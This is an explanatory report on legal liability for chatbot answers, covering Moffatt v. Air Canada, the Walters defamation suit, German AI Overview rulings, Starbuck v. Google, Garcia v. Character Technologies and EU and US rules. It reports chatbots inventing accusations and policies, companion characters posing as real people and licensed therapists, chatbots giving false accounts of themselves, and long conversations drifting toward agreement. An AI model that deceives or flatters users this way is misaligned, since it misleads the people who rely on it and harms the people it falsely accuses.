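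However, source quality was largely unrelated to whether the sources supported the claims. An AI Overview can cite an excellent newspaper for something the newspaper never reported, so replacing bad sources with good ones would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Few readers are likely to notice the mismatch. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI Overviews increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%, but users were no more satisfied. Checking a link also doesn't help when the page itself is wrong, like the one where the journalist ranked himself first at eating hot dogs.

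The best evidence for search assistants is the BBC News test, which showed that searching makes chatbots far more accurate about recent events. That benefit comes from retrieval and would remain if the product hid its links. The links mostly help people who have a reason to check, such as auditors, journalists and lawyers. In the Munich case, the judges compared the AI Overviews with the linked pages and found that none of the pages connected the publishers with the companies behind the scams. Nobody could check a chatbot character's false claim this way, because it comes with no sources.

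### Assistants that do both jobs

ChatGPT can look up a train time and play a pirate in the same conversation, using the same model. The user may switch between the two without saying so, and sometimes without noticing. Allan Brooks began with a question about pi that any search assistant could have answered. Three weeks later, his conversation was closer to a science fiction story, but he took it for research. Some of Bing Chat's testers also used a search product for entertainment.

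General assistants therefore combine weaknesses of both types. Users expect factual answers, as they do from a search engine, but a long conversation can pull the model toward agreement or drama. Only some answers come with links, and a reader who has learned to trust those may not notice when the chatbot guesses instead of searching. Classifying each use makes more sense than assigning the whole product to one category, and several of the court cases depend on what the person was using the chatbot for at the time.

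### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount within a week and didn't get it.

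Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, since customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another.

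The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. Small claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The tribunal's reasoning would apply either way, because the tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website.

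### Mark Walters and the invented embezzlement

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

In May 2025, a judge ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order and describes three separate reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl knew ChatGPT made things up and had seen its warnings. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with "actual malice", the higher standard for public figures. Third, Walters admitted that the summary had done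 him no harm. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, had confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to make up facts. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Judging negligence therefore requires a standard for how careful a chatbot company should be, and Walters offered no evidence of what that standard is. According to Eric Goldman's blog, if courts measure care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI will more or less set its own standard.

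The order ended the case in that court. It is weak guidance for other cases, because few will involve a reader this suspicious or a plaintiff who concedes they suffered no damage.

### AI Overviews in Munich and Berlin

The Munich publishers had a stronger case. When people typed the name of their online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". With that word added, the AI Overview began with "Yes", stated that the shop was known for dubious practices, listed warning signs and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited, a law firm's article about another business, didn't mention the publishers. The search worked like a question with a false premise, except that Google's own software had suggested the premise.

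Google argued that AI Overviews only display other people's information. German courts have long given search engines some protection on that basis. A search engine can't investigate every page it finds, so it only has to act when someone points out an obvious violation. In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) decided that this protection didn't apply, because the AI Overview had its own wording and structure and made accusations that none of the linked pages contained. Google could also check the overview against the linked pages without contacting anyone.

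The judges also reasoned that if Google weren't responsible, the victims of an invented accusation could often have nobody to sue. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because those pages hadn't accused them of anything.

The court's reasoning fits false claims that an AI Overview makes up much better than false claims it repeats. If the Overview accurately summarizes a false article, the victim can at least sue the article's publisher. The court's point about wording and structure could still apply, but it could not argue that the victim would otherwise have no one to sue.

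The publishers had complained to Google on February 2. Google replied by email that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they resubmitted through an online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the ruling, the AI Overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court still issued an order, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, because the software might produce the old accusations again. It rejected two of the publishers' requests, including one about an alleged partnership with a debt collector, which they hadn't shown to be false.

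The publishers sought an order to stop the statements rather than damages. German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order, so they could win without proving carelessness, which Walters had failed to prove. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported in June that the ruling wasn't final and that Google planned to appeal.

A few days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews in a case brought by a perfume company over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the court rejected the trademark and unfair competition claims because users understand that AI summaries are drawn from other websites and the search engine merely supplies the technology.

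Grünecker considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works in practice. That approach fits accurate summaries well, but it is less convincing for a case like the publishers', since users who assume that an accusation came from a website will be wrong if no website made it. The two courts also faced different questions. One had to decide whether Google had used someone's trademarks in its own advertising, and the other who was responsible for a false accusation.

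### Robby Starbuck and Bard

In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a defamation suit over Bard, the general chatbot that preceded Gemini. Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. The ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

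Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased its model against him, and says he learned this from Bard. The judge declined to rule out, before the parties had exchanged any evidence, that a chatbot could review its own programming. Bard's explanation is probably very weak evidence, since Grok and ChatGPT have both given users false accounts of themselves. Google's internal records would be much better evidence.

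### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Among other things, she alleged that the app lacked proper age checks and that its characters presented themselves as real people and licensed therapists.

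The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words, as it protects films and video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product, so Garcia could bring product liability claims over design defects such as the missing age checks, but not over ideas the characters expressed.

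Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so her case won't produce a final answer to either question.

Lawsuits over search answers have mostly been about whether a statement was false and who was responsible for it, while those over companion chatbots have been about how the company designed and described the product. Garcia didn't have to prove that her son believed any particular false statement, and Pennsylvania doesn't have to prove that anyone believed Emilie. This difference fits the kinds of harm involved fairly well. A false accusation can damage a business in one sentence, whereas harm from a companion chatbot may build up over months of messages, none of which would support a lawsuit on its own.

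### How much disclaimers counted

Disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat Walters, but Riehl had also received more specific warnings. AEI quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he provided and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. He also knew from experience that it made things up. According to the ABA Journal, he had to ask for the summary repeatedly.

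Google has tried a similar defense for AI Overviews. According to Mealey's, in *Google* (2026), the company told a federal judge in Illinois in January that an AI Overview could not have defamed a man, because the disclaimers meant that ordinary users would not believe it conveyed facts. This argument is hard to reconcile with Google's 2024 description of AI Overviews as showing only information that top web results support. It also assumes readers know that a machine wrote the answer, but Xu and colleagues point out that many may not.

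Google's lawyers made a similar argument in Munich, saying that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges compared the AI Overview to a newspaper headline that people read without opening the paper. A false headline is still false even if the article would correct it. They also observed that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It is therefore hard for a company to defend a summary by saying nobody should rely on it while promoting it as a way to save time.

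Air Canada relied on the link in its chatbot's answer and on contract terms that it failed to submit as evidence, not on a disclaimer in the chat. In Florida, Character.AI's notice that its characters were fictional didn't get Garcia's case dismissed, and such a notice has little to do with a claim about age checks.

In a defamation case, a warning to the reader can defeat the claim of a third party who never saw it. That is fair if the warning stops readers from believing the accusation, because it then protects the third party's reputation too. But a court that assumes a standard notice does this may be mistaken, since the experiments reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues mostly failed to find such an effect. There is a stronger case for giving weight to specific warnings like the ones Riehl received.

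### Rules that treat the two types differently

The European Union's AI Act mostly treats search assistants and entertainment chatbots alike. Since August 2026 it has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, need a label, but the Act is more lenient with evidently artistic or fictional works, where the label can be unobtrusive enough not to spoil the work. The Act doesn't give people a way to sue over a false answer. LG München I noted that it only lets them complain to the regulator, in addition to whatever other laws allow.

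The EU's Digital Services Act treats search assistants and entertainment chatbots differently, mainly because of their size. Search engines and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to elections and public health. Google Search and Bing have had these duties since 2023. Character.AI, with perhaps 20 million monthly users worldwide, is too small to have them. The same law protects services from some liability for other people's content, but the Munich court held that this protection didn't cover the AI Overviews in the publishers' case. If the ruling is upheld on appeal, Google will have the extra duties of a large search engine without its usual protection when AI Overviews contain false claims.

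In the United States, the clearest differences are in state laws on companion chatbots. California's, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to make clear that a companion isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York's rule about regular reminders also covers only companions. A separate California law prohibits any AI system from implying that it has a health care license, which is what Emilie did in Pennsylvania.

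None of these companion laws requires a character's other statements to be true, which is sensible for products that tell stories. No equivalent law sets an accuracy standard for search answers, so people harmed by false ones have to rely on general defamation and misrepresentation law.

California's companion chatbot law exempts chatbots used only for customer service or for tasks such as research and technical help. Otherwise, it covers any system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT can do all of these things, even if a particular user only asks it about trains.
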